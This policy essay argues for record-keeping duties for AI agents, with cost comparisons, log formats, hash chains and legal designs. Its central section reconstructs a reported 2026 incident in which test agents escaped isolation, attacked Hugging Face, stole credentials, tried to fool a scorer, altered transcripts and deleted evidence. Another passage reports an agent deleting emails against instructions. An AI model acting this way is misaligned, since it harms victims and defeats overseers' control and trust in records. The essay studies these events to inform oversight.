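When the SEC approved the plan for the database in 2016, it estimated that the database would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the original 2025 budget at more than $248 million. The plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

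Regulators have since cut the cost. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) gives a revised total of $147 million, of which $77.5 million pays for cloud hosting. At the 2024 volume, the total would be about $1 per million events, against almost $4 in the 2016 estimate. The total still rose because trading grew so much. A scheme for agents could also cost more in total even as the cost per event falls, since companies can add agents faster than they can hire staff.

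If each of the lender's 10 million tasks produced 50 events, its logs would cost about $500 a year at that rate. This is only a rough estimate, because a small system would lack the database's economies of scale and the $147 million excludes what brokers spend on collecting and reporting their own data.

### Who bears the cost

The Consolidated Audit Trail has also led to a long dispute over who should pay for it. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* notes that an appeals court struck down one funding arrangement in July 2025, and the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) replaced it the following March. The 2026 budget charges brokers twice as much as the exchanges and their self-regulatory body combined, but most of the year's money comes from reserves. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct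 Control of the CAT* that the SEC should fund the system from its own budget, which would move the cost away from the industry.

Most agent logs would need no central database, so the deployer or provider would pay for them first and might pass the cost on to customers. Storage costs rise with use, so small firms would usually pay less. Making a log usable is closer to a fixed cost. If it took $50,000 of engineering, that would be 5% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of $1 million and 0.005% for one with a turnover of $1 billion.

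Small firms would therefore bear a larger burden relative to their size if each had to build its own system, as Guda and colleagues did. A provider could do that work once and spread the cost across all its customers. If providers had to supply a usable log as standard, a small lender would pay mainly for storage and answering requests.

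## Whether an agent's records can be relied on

Record-keeping duties exist so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. Some critics doubt that an AI agent's log can be good enough for this, and object that the duty would be futile. If agents' records are too incomplete, too easy to alter or too hard to read, the duty costs money and achieves nothing. A bad log could even do harm if, for example, a lender showed it to a court as proof that its agent had behaved properly.

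Poor records support an exemption only if nobody can improve them. When two-hour cockpit recordings turned out to be too short, the FAA required longer ones instead of dropping the requirement. The objection that record-keeping is futile therefore depends on why agents' records are unreliable.

### What a usable record contains

Programmers write debugging logs to find faults in their own software. They keep whatever helps with that, delete it when they need the space and ask a colleague about anything unclear. An examiner who looks into a refused loan a year later has different needs. The table lists them and explains why a debugging log may not meet them.

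| Item | What the examiner asks | Why a debugging log may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Which system acted, and can anyone run it again? | It names the program but not the model inside it |
| Authority | Who set the task, and what did they allow? | It shows that a password worked, not that the agent had permission to use it |
| Inputs | What had the agent read by then? | It shortens long documents or leaves them out |
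| Tool calls | What did the agent do, when and in what order? | Each program keeps its own log, with no shared case number |
| Results | What did each call return? | It may keep only the errors |
| Human approvals | Who agreed, and what did they see first? | The approval happened by email or in another system |

While official standards are still in draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. Sharif works for a security company and submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing. Sharif says that vendors use different formats and different names for the same action, so nobody can compare agents across systems. Many logs also fail to link an action to a particular agent or to group the steps of one job, and someone could edit them later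 without leaving a trace.

Under Sharif's format, every entry gives the time, the agent and its software version, the job it was doing, the type of action and the outcome. The agent's system makes a separate entry each time the agent calls a tool, receives a response, passes work to another agent or refers a decision to a person. The model's identity is optional, as is the note that a person overrode the agent. Both seem too important to leave out of the record of a credit decision. The model's identity matters because a provider can replace the model without changing the agent's version number.

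The format is weakest in how it records authority. An entry can show how an agent gained access, for example with a key, but it need not include who set the task or what they allowed. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, agents used working credentials that belonged to the platform's users, so a log that recorded only whose credentials were used would have pointed to them.

To protect privacy, Sharif would keep documents out of the log and store only a short code calculated from each one, called a hash. If the lender later produces a payslip in court, the court can use the hash to check whether it is the payslip the agent read. Nobody can recover a payslip from its hash, so the lender would also need to keep the documents in a separate file, with tighter limits on who may open it.

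### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash works like a fingerprint for a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and even a small change should produce a different one. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing one entry affects all the later ones.

A toy version with small numbers calculates each entry's hash by multiplying the previous entry's hash by 31, adding the number in the new entry, and taking the remainder after dividing by 997. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses zero as the previous hash.

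Suppose a lender's agent reads a payslip that shows a monthly income of $2,900, enters $1,900 by mistake and refuses the loan. The log records a refusal as 2. The last column shows the hashes that result if the lender later changes the first entry to 1,900 to hide the mistake and recalculates everything.

| Entry | Number | Previous hash | Its own hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
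| 1. Income on the payslip | 2,900 | 0 | 906 | 903 |
| 2. Income the agent entered | 1,900 | 906 | 76 | 980 |
| 3. Decision | 2 | 76 | 364 | 472 |

If the lender changes only the first entry, an examiner who recalculates its hash will get 903. The second entry still contains 906, so the examiner knows that someone has changed the first.

The lender could cover this up by putting 903 in the second entry. That changes the second entry's hash to 980, so the lender must update the third entry too, and the final hash becomes 472. The chain is consistent again, so the examiner can detect the change only if someone outside the lender's control kept the original final hash, 364.

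The toy version is easy to cheat because changing 2,900 to 1,903 would leave the first hash at 906. Sharif specifies SHA-256, a standard function that produces a 64-character hash and makes it impractical to find a second text with the same hash.

A chain can allow entries to be deleted. If privacy law requires a lender to erase an entry, Sharif's format replaces it with a marker that keeps the original hash, so the examiner can see that an entry was there and why it was removed.

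But a hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent opened a second payslip and the software failed to record it, all the hashes would still match. Sharif's format requires the system to add an entry after a crash explaining any gap, and recommends that it finish each job with a count of the entries. This helps only with gaps that the system notices.

A chain also cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start. If the agent misread the payslip and wrote 1,900 in the first entry, the chain would protect that error as securely as a correct figure. A digital signature does not solve the problem either. It shows which agent's key signed the entry, but a mistaken or hijacked agent can still sign.

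### Piecing together the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident was a difficult test of agents' records, and no single organisation had a complete record of what the agents involved did. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws, and intended the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, including the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

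Hugging Face had to begin investigating without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own computers and finished in hours what they would have expected to take days.

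Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's fuller account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs it retrieved from an outside machine the agents had taken over, and matched them with records from its own systems. Without those logs, it would have seen mainly the effects on its own systems.

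OpenAI had evidence of its own but did not connect it to the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to an earlier run of the same test in which agents were already exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

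A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own records contained the names of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The companies identified the attacker by comparing records that each had kept separately.

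Three researchers from outside both companies then examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning traces. These records showed how the agents had divided the work and who had coordinated it, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own systems.

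A security company writing in SC World found other evidence in two public repositories that the agents had used for storage, and retrieved 510 of the 544 items in them. These included stolen files and the agents' own tools, but the uploads spanned only eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, uses a larger collection of more than 80,000 pieces of code, which its researchers reassembled from public web links the agents had created. The researchers reported that agents had ignored a warning that data was sensitive, searched Hugging Face's internal messages and tried to delete evidence. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and said it already had the same material. But it had not known about this list of links, which had stayed online for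 more than two months.

Outsiders have less evidence to work from when they don't know which agents they are looking for. In a related episode, thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used a German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely activity by such agents to at least 14 websites. One volunteer told his own AI agent to search for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. If the agents had carried a reliable identifier, he would not have had to use the style of the posts to infer who wrote them.

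### Missing records

METR's team did not receive most of the evidence at first. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. The table shows how the set of transcripts grew.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the agents' activity | What the team could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time | Too little for confident conclusions |
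| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | The order of the large joint projects, and that agents had altered some records |

The 90% figure comes from a check in which the team picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and believed they had found the right agent for six more. In an earlier attempt with the smaller set, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack.

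Comparing two sets of records kept for different reasons can therefore show how much is missing from one of them. The team could not have measured the gap this way from the transcripts alone. A court could check a lender's records the same way, by comparing the agent's log with the decision letters applicants received.

The final set still had gaps. Part of the activity disappeared when the agents' computing environments restarted, and some transcripts seem to stop early. The agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere. OpenAI supplied approximate start and end times for each transcript but no times for individual actions, which the team had to estimate. OpenAI later retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which the team used to check its method.

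Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects an outside cause but doesn't know what it was. A person may have stopped them, or a system may have failed. A usable audit trail would show the cause, because it would record what people and other systems did to the agents.

These omissions are serious, but most can be fixed with existing methods. Software can attach a time to each action and save entries before an environment restarts, and a developer can record why a run ended.

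### Altered records

METR estimates that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations it found were small experiments and easy to recognise, and it found no successful attempt to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript. It could not rule out better-hidden changes. A hash chain would not have exposed the alterations METR found, because those entries were already false when the system first stored them.

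OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But METR describes changes in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different logs, but readers cannot tell without access to them.

METR also could not rule out that agents had deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages. METR considers this unlikely, since it saw only failed attempts and little reason for agents to try. If an outside system had received hashes of the messages as they appeared, METR could have checked for tampering.

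This is the strongest evidence for the futility objection. A loan officer who lies in a file note is a familiar problem, but here the agents had technical access to the records kept about them. Even so, the alterations did not prevent an investigation. Hugging Face's own logs, which OpenAI's agents did not write, confirmed that the attack had happened.

### Unreadable records

A complete and accurate record may still be too long for anyone to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR's team had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free.

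Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also used. The other attacking agents used an unreleased research model. METR found no case in which its analyst agents had lied, but it was not confident that it would have noticed.

METR found that one analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a case in which an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR worries that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

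The team checked samples by hand, but the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and many messages were hard to understand out of context. METR is less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident. It also says people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

Independent storage would not have fixed this problem. A second model from another developer might have helped, since it would have had no part in the attack and might have made different mistakes. Hugging Face had already analysed its logs with another company's model. Better-structured records would also have reduced the work, because payments with their own labelled entries can all be found without a language model.

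The difficulty is also partly due to scale. An examiner investigating one refused loan may need to read a few dozen pages, and the July incident provides little evidence about whether a person can do that.

### Whether reasoning traces reveal motives

Without reasoning traces, investigators had trouble working out the agents' goal. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they meant to steal the solutions to the test. The company writing in SC World agreed that they were trying to cheat, but noted that their tools could do far more than that required. Nothing in the files distinguished these tools from those of an attacker with much wider ambitions.

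METR, which could read the traces, reached a different view. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. They also believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, although METR understands that OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents' interest in altering their records makes little sense without that belief, which was visible only in the traces.

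Agents were also frank in their traces. They wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task and then joined it. METR searched for agents that had disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their traces about trying to deceive the scorer.

METR suggests that the models may be this frank because OpenAI tries not to train them on their traces. If so, models from a developer that does train on traces may be less frank.

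This evidence is also limited because investigators search traces for revealing words, so they would miss a motive that an agent never wrote down. For example, a lender's agent might cite an applicant's low income in its trace when it would have approved someone with the same income from a richer postcode. The trace would look reasonable, and only rerunning the application with a different postcode would show that the postcode had affected the decision.

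METR could not run tests of that kind on the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut the model down and blocked access to it, and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. That was a sensible safety measure, but it meant that the traces were the main evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

Nobody should therefore accept a trace alone as proof of a motive, but an examiner can use it to decide what to check. If a trace gives a missing document as the reason the agent refused a loan, the examiner can check the action log to see whether the agent ever looked for that document.

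Traces can also warn people in time to act. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and its staff had not stopped the test after the alert in June. Still, the estimate suggests that the traces contained useful evidence while nobody was reading them.

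### The case for independent custody

Many of the doubts about the July records come from who could access them and who controlled them, which is a reason to change their custody. An exemption would leave outsiders with even less evidence, and a provider could qualify for it by building a worse log.

The first step is to separate the record from the agent. In the Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that monitoring must run independently of an agent and not rely on its own reports. METR's findings support this. It searched the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did so. A hospital could make its monitoring more independent by sending its agent's log to a system where the agent has no administrator rights.

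A separate system is no use if it only copies what the agent reports. It should record actions where they take effect, for example at the payment service or the patient database. The hospital would then have an entry for each deleted file even if the agent didn't report the deletion.

The second step is to take the record out of the control of the company whose conduct is in question. In METR's investigation, OpenAI chose the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out message boards that agents had used in training since May and attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team could not search the company's systems directly, and it relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unedited, although it saw no sign of editing.

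OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited the team to 30 verbatim extracts from the traces, so the report includes others only in paraphrase. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the removals disclosed in it. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits, but it acknowledges that its wish for companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

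METR praises OpenAI for its openness, and the company supplied far more data than it had first offered, though it could have refused. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though EU law might. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that a voluntary system has limits and that lawmakers should expand the current rules. Another developer in OpenAI's position might have released nothing, leaving investigators with only Hugging Face's records and whatever the agents had left in public.

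The main objection to independent custody is that it creates a new target for thieves. Agents' logs can contain passwords, medical details and trade secrets. Hugging Face was glad to have analysed its logs on its own computers, because no stolen credentials left its systems. An outside body that stored full logs for thousands of companies would be far more attractive to an attacker than any one of those companies.

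An outside body could avoid most of that risk by holding only hashes, which reveal nothing readable about the applicants. Sharif recommends storing the final hash of each task in a separate system that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. In the toy example, the lender would keep the log and the outside body would hold only the number 364. Real hashes are 64 characters long, so a lender with 10 million tasks a year would need about 640 megabytes to store them, before labels or backups.

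Stored hashes would stop the lender from rewriting its log without detection, but they would not ensure that the log records the right things or entitle anyone to read it. An applicant would still depend on rules for both.

Brokers can fairly object that Rule 17a-4 already lets them hold their own records. If agents' records only had to meet the same standard, a lender could keep its agent's log on similar terms, as long as the agent could not alter it. The case for keeping a hash of the log outside the company is strongest where one company holds nearly all the evidence, as OpenAI did for its agents' messages and traces.

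It is much weaker for an agent that books holidays, because the agent cannot change the hotel's records or the bank's.

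## Rules between full parity and full exemption

A legislature can set each of the five elements of a record-keeping duty separately, so it does not have to choose between full parity and full exemption. For example, it could require a lender to keep its credit agent's reasoning trace for 90 days, under seal, with no fine for gaps. For the log of the agent's actions, it could require 25 months, let applicants see their own entries and fine the lender if any were missing. The rule for the reasoning trace would be stricter than parity because a loan officer's unspoken thoughts leave no record, but also more lenient because US lenders must keep for 25 months any notes a loan officer relied on.

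Lawmakers already grade record-keeping duties for people and companies, usually by the size of the organisation or by what is at stake.

### Relief for small organisations

The GDPR requires organisations to keep a register of how they use personal data. The register lists purposes, kinds of data and recipients, so it describes an organisation's general activities but does not show what happened in one person's case.

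The GDPR's current record-keeping exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 employees is narrow. It applies only if they use personal data occasionally and avoid special categories such as health data, according to PPC Land's *GDPR relaxes record-keeping for companies under 750 employees*. They also lose the exemption if their use of data is likely to put people's rights at any risk. EM Law (2025) reports that the EU's data protection authorities expect most businesses, whatever their size, to handle data that may create a risk.

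The EU is about to widen its record-keeping exemption for smaller organisations. Under the agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees will need to register an activity only if it is likely to create a high risk, or if it is a core activity that requires a data protection officer, such as monitoring people on a large scale. The change does not apply to public authorities. The European Parliament approved it on 24 November 2026, and the Council still has to adopt it formally, according to Entrevue's *European Union*.

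In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia expects the change to achieve "barely anything". Companies will still have to work out which of their activities are high-risk, and many will choose to record at least some activities because the records help them see and account for what they do.

Headcount is also a poor measure of an organisation's power once agents do much of its work. A lender with 20 employees and 5,000 agents would count as small, but it would still have to register its credit decisions, because the GDPR lists extensive automated evaluation of people as high-risk when it leads to significant decisions about them. For agents, the level of risk therefore matters more than the number of employees.

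### The $10,000 threshold and splitting

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury and keep a copy of each report for five years. The threshold spares banks the paperwork for ordinary deposits, but a customer can try to avoid a report by splitting one deposit into several, such as depositing $27,000 as $9,000 on each of three days.

American law has two defences against this. A bank must add up the cash transactions it knows are for the same person in one business day. Congress also made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legitimate.

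AI agents cannot carry banknotes, but they can split electronic payments, purchases or official filings. A person who splits deposits has to keep going back to the bank, and every helper is a possible witness. For an agent, making a hundred payments takes little more effort than making one. In *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the international Financial Stability Board, Stephen T warns that criminals could move money through networks of agents, creating disposable sub-agents as needed. Laundering that takes people days might then take seconds. No single bank would see the full pattern, so the activity might look low-risk to each of them.

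Splitting is also harder to prove when an agent does it. The American offence requires intent to avoid the report, but developers routinely design agents to break a job into steps and share it among sub-agents. An investigator would need the principal's instructions, and perhaps the agent's reasoning trace, to tell evasion from normal operation.

Suppose a law required deployers to log only their agents' payments of $1,000 or more. An agent could spend $50,000 in a hundred payments of $500, and the deployer would not have to record any of them. Anyone trying to detect this would have to add up the small payments, but the law would have made those records optional. A safer law would require deployers to log the amount, time and recipient of every payment, and to add the supporting documents and approvals only for larger ones.

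Adding up payments also requires knowing whose they are. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, point out that an agent typically presents its user's credentials, so a bank or shop sees only the user. They want the US standards agency, NIST, to develop credentials that identify the user, the company that controls the agent and the limits of the agent's authority. A bank could then total the payments made by all of a user's agents, though it still would not see payments made through other banks.

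### Duties triggered by consequences

Lawmakers could base the record-keeping duty on what an agent does to other people rather than on what type of system it is. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the EU AI Act for attaching its heaviest duties to a system's intended use or to the computing power behind a model. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and setting, all of which can change after release, so the Act probably misses the hospital agent with administrator rights.

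Gardhouse and colleagues contrast the Act with recent laws in California and New York, which base heightened duties on the developer's characteristics. This avoids classifying each system, but the laws cover only large developers, so they may not apply to a highly capable agent from a small company.

Stephen T would tie the financial sector's safeguards to an agent's authority. He would consider whether it can move money, bind the institution, or create or direct other agents, and whether it deals with outsiders. He expects such criteria to last longer than labels like "agentic AI". He describes himself as an independent practitioner who works on compliance controls for agents' financial activity, so stricter rules could increase demand for his expertise.

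A duty based on consequences would cover the hospital agent and exempt an agent that sorts photographs. But nobody knows an action's consequences until afterwards, when it is too late to start recording. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who reported in February 2026 that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. A log that began only once the agent caused harm would have left out her instruction, which is the evidence that the agent disobeyed.

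Lawmakers could use an agent's abilities to decide whether it needs a log, and the consequences of its actions to decide how long to keep the entries. Flight data recorders already work this way, since airlines must keep the data longer only after a serious accident. This approach suits sudden harms, such as a deleted database, but works poorly for credit decisions, because an applicant may not suspect an error for a year.

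Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose requiring companies that develop or deploy agents for consumers to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Companies would report unauthorized actions, financial damage and major, harmful departures from a user's instructions, with shorter deadlines for more serious incidents. The proposal would cover a case like the deleted emails, which is far less serious than the catastrophic risks addressed in most bills about advanced models. But companies without logs may notice few of the incidents they would have to report.

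### Records held by the user

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that people be entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own hardware. The record would stay with them, so a provider would not gain another store of private information. It would also help users in disputes with providers. The owner of the deleted emails, for example, could show what she had told the agent to do.

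In Zhang's software, PunkGo, the agent submits each action to a separate program, which checks the agent's permissions and records the action in the log. The program can also hold a risky action until a person approves it.

PunkGo protects the log with a tree of hashes instead of a chain. The program hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, round by round, until only one is left. Eight entries take three rounds. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the user shows the entry and the hash it was paired with in each round, and an examiner checks that these produce the same final hash.

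Proving that one entry is in a log of 10,000 takes only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. This helps privacy, because someone could prove that an agent cancelled one booking without showing the other 9,999 entries. In Zhang's tests on a desktop computer, the program handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person.

The log has important gaps. It records what the agent reports, and the program does not check whether the action really happened that way. It also omits actions that the program refuses. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, and the five that were outside the agent's permissions left no entry. An investigator may care most about such attempts. Zhang argues that each attempt uses up part of the agent's budget, which would limit repeated probing, but in the design as described, the program rejects a forbidden action before deducting from the budget. Zhang notes that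 the program could optionally log refusals.

The last gap is that anyone with full control of the computer can stop the program, change the entries and build a new tree. On a private laptop, that person is usually the owner, whose own conduct may be in question. Zhang suggests periodically publishing the final hash outside the machine, which would expose later changes. Even then, the owner could delete the log or refuse to show it, so a neighbour harmed by the agent would need a court's help.

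Zhang runs the PunkGo project and therefore has a stake in the idea's success, although the software is free and open source.

### Sealed records that open on cause

Under a sealed-record rule, an outside custodian would store the log in encrypted form and could open and read it only for a defined cause, such as an accident or a court order. This goes further than depositing a hash, because the custodian would still have the log if the company lost or destroyed its own copy.

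Cryptographers can divide the key so that nobody can open the log alone. In a toy version, the key is the number 7. Software draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives one point on it to each of three parties:

- the user gets (1, 10)
- the custodian gets (2, 13)
- the court gets (3, 16)

Any two of them can draw the line and read the key from it. One point alone doesn't help, because a line through it can start at any number. Real systems use the same principle with enormous numbers and a form of remainder arithmetic.

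The user could then open the log with the custodian's help. If the user refused, a court could do the same. A thief who broke into the custodian's computers would get unreadable files and one share of each key, which is useless on its own. As long as the shares are kept apart, this removes much of the worry that a central store would attract attackers.

The US government tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls and split each device's key between two government agencies. The public distrusted it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. A deployer could cheat similarly by sending the custodian encrypted nonsense. A custodian who cannot read a log cannot tell whether it is complete, so someone would have to open a random sample from time to time.

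Good cause is also difficult to define. If rejected loan applicants had to show evidence of an error before anyone opened the log, many could not, because the evidence would be in the log. The law could require less evidence from people whom the agent's act directly affected. An applicant with a refusal letter might be allowed to see the entries for that application without giving any further reason, while a request to search everyone's entries would need a judge's approval.

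Docusign, which sells electronic signatures and agreement-management software, favours outside custody. In a paper on the National Association of Secretaries of State website, Docusign's Jacob Dale imagines a business owner who finds that an agent has replaced her company's officers in the state register without her approval. With a good audit trail, officials could look up what the agent relied on, what it filed and who approved it. Dale recommends that states require tamper-evident logs for high-risk filings and those that carry a fee.

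The example is persuasive, but Docusign has an obvious commercial interest. Its paper presents modern agreement management, which is Docusign's own business, as a blueprint, and suggests that states write the new requirements into their contracts with suppliers. The paper also limits the log to inputs, outputs and human decisions, leaving out the model's internal workings. That limit is sensible for most disputes, and it also suits companies that want to keep those workings secret. Other vendors have similar interests, including the security company that employs Sharif, who proposed the common log format.

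### Presumptions and safe harbours

The law could also let companies choose whether to keep records, but make them bear the risk in court if they don't. If an agent's deployer could not produce a record of a disputed act, the court would presume the other side's account was true unless the deployer proved otherwise. A safe harbour would instead protect a company that could produce the record.

American wage law uses a similar presumption. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that if an employer has not kept proper records of working hours, employees can rely on a reasonable estimate, which the employer must then rebut. That rule reinforces an existing duty to keep records, but lawmakers could use a presumption for agents instead of imposing such a duty.

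The EU has partly adopted such a rule in its new Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. The company only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, so one that never made a log may avoid this presumption. A court can still presume a defect on other grounds, such as when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but not a refused loan.

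A broader presumption could change a lender's incentives. Suppose ten applicants whom the agent refused sue for $10,000 each, and the agent was wrong to refuse four of them and right to refuse the other six. A full log would cost $10,000 to keep.

| | Lender keeps a full log | Lender keeps no log |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | $50,000: the log, and four lost cases | $10,000, if only one applicant can prove the error |
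| Presumption against the lender | $50,000: the log, and four lost cases | $100,000: all ten cases |

Under the presumption, the lender saves $50,000 by keeping a log, whereas it would otherwise save $40,000 by having none. No regulator has to specify what the log contains.

The effect disappears if few people sue. If only one wrongly refused applicant sued, the lender would pay $20,000 with a log and $10,000 without one, even under the presumption. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits alone will not hold companies to account when their agents steer users towards the companies' partners, because users usually cannot see the harm and each loses little money. A presumption could also be harsh on a small business that lost its records by accident, and it might attract false claims against companies with poor logs.

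Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act provides a safe harbour, a defence for companies that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. To use it, a company may need to document its policies and testing, but not what its agent did in a particular case. The law therefore rewards careful management more than good records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so people who are harmed cannot sue under it.

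Lawmakers could instead protect companies that hand over a complete log of the disputed act, but they would have to limit that protection. If a lender's log proves that its agent misread a payslip, the lender should still compensate the applicant. Otherwise it could avoid liability for the error by disclosing it. It would be safer to reduce the regulator's fine and leave the applicant's claim intact.

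### Three agents under the four designs

The table applies the designs to a calendar agent on a private laptop, a bank's credit agent and a laboratory's internal research agents. It shows one plausible version of each design, and a legislature could choose other periods. Existing duties, such as those under Regulation B, would still apply.

| Agent | Design | What is in the record | Who holds it | How long | Who may read it |
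|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar agent | Consequence trigger | Payments and changes to other people's bookings | The user | 60 days, or longer after a complaint | The user, and a court in a dispute |
| | User-held record | Every action | The user | The user's choice | The user, and anyone the user shows |
| | Sealed record | Payments and changes to other people's bookings, encrypted | An outside custodian | 6 months | The user, and others with a court order |
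| | Presumption or safe harbour | Whatever the user chooses | The user | The user's choice | The other side in a lawsuit |
| Credit agent | Consequence trigger | For each decision: documents read, figures entered, permissions, model version and outcome | The bank | 25 months | Regulators, and applicants for their own cases |
| | User-held record | Every action | The bank | The bank's choice | The bank |
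| | Sealed record | Every action and the reasoning trace, encrypted | An outside custodian | 25 months | Regulators with cause, and applicants for the actions in their own cases |
| | Presumption or safe harbour | Whatever the bank expects to need in court | The bank | Until applicants can no longer sue | Applicants who sue |
| Research agents | Consequence trigger | Contact with outside systems, credentials used and changes in permissions | The laboratory | 60 days, or several years after an escape | Regulators and victims after an escape |
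| | User-held record | Every action | The laboratory | The laboratory's choice | The laboratory |
| | Sealed record | Every action, message and reasoning trace, encrypted | An outside custodian | 1 year | Investigators after an escape or a victim's report |
| | Presumption or safe harbour | Whatever the laboratory expects to need in court | The laboratory | Until victims can no longer sue | A victim who knows which laboratory to sue |

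For the calendar agent, a user-held record gives the owner useful evidence and exposes little to anyone else. Requiring outside custody seems disproportionate, because millions of people would have to deposit encrypted diaries in case a few of them harmed someone. A presumption against users without logs would also be harsh, since most private users don't know how to keep one.

The same user-held record does little for loan applicants, because the agent's user is the bank. Zhang's principle would entitle the bank to a complete history and the applicant to nothing. A consequence trigger works better, because every refusal affects someone and the bank knows when it has issued one. US applicants generally have five years to sue for credit discrimination, so a presumption might make the bank keep its log for longer than 25 months. But the bank would decide what went into the log, and it could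 leave out anything it did not expect to help its case.

The research agents are the hardest case for a presumption, because it helps a victim only if the victim knows whom to sue. After the July 2026 attack, a presumption against OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face until the two companies had compared their records.

A consequence trigger with a 60-day log would have preserved the records of the attack, because OpenAI traced it to its own agents within about two weeks of its start. It might have lost the earliest entries from the message boards that agents had been using in training since May. A sealed record of everything would have kept those entries, but it would have given a custodian the laboratory's unpublished research, which developers are likely to resist even if the custodian cannot read it. A laboratory could instead keep the full log and deposit only the hashes, as long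 as the law required it to open the log after an escape.
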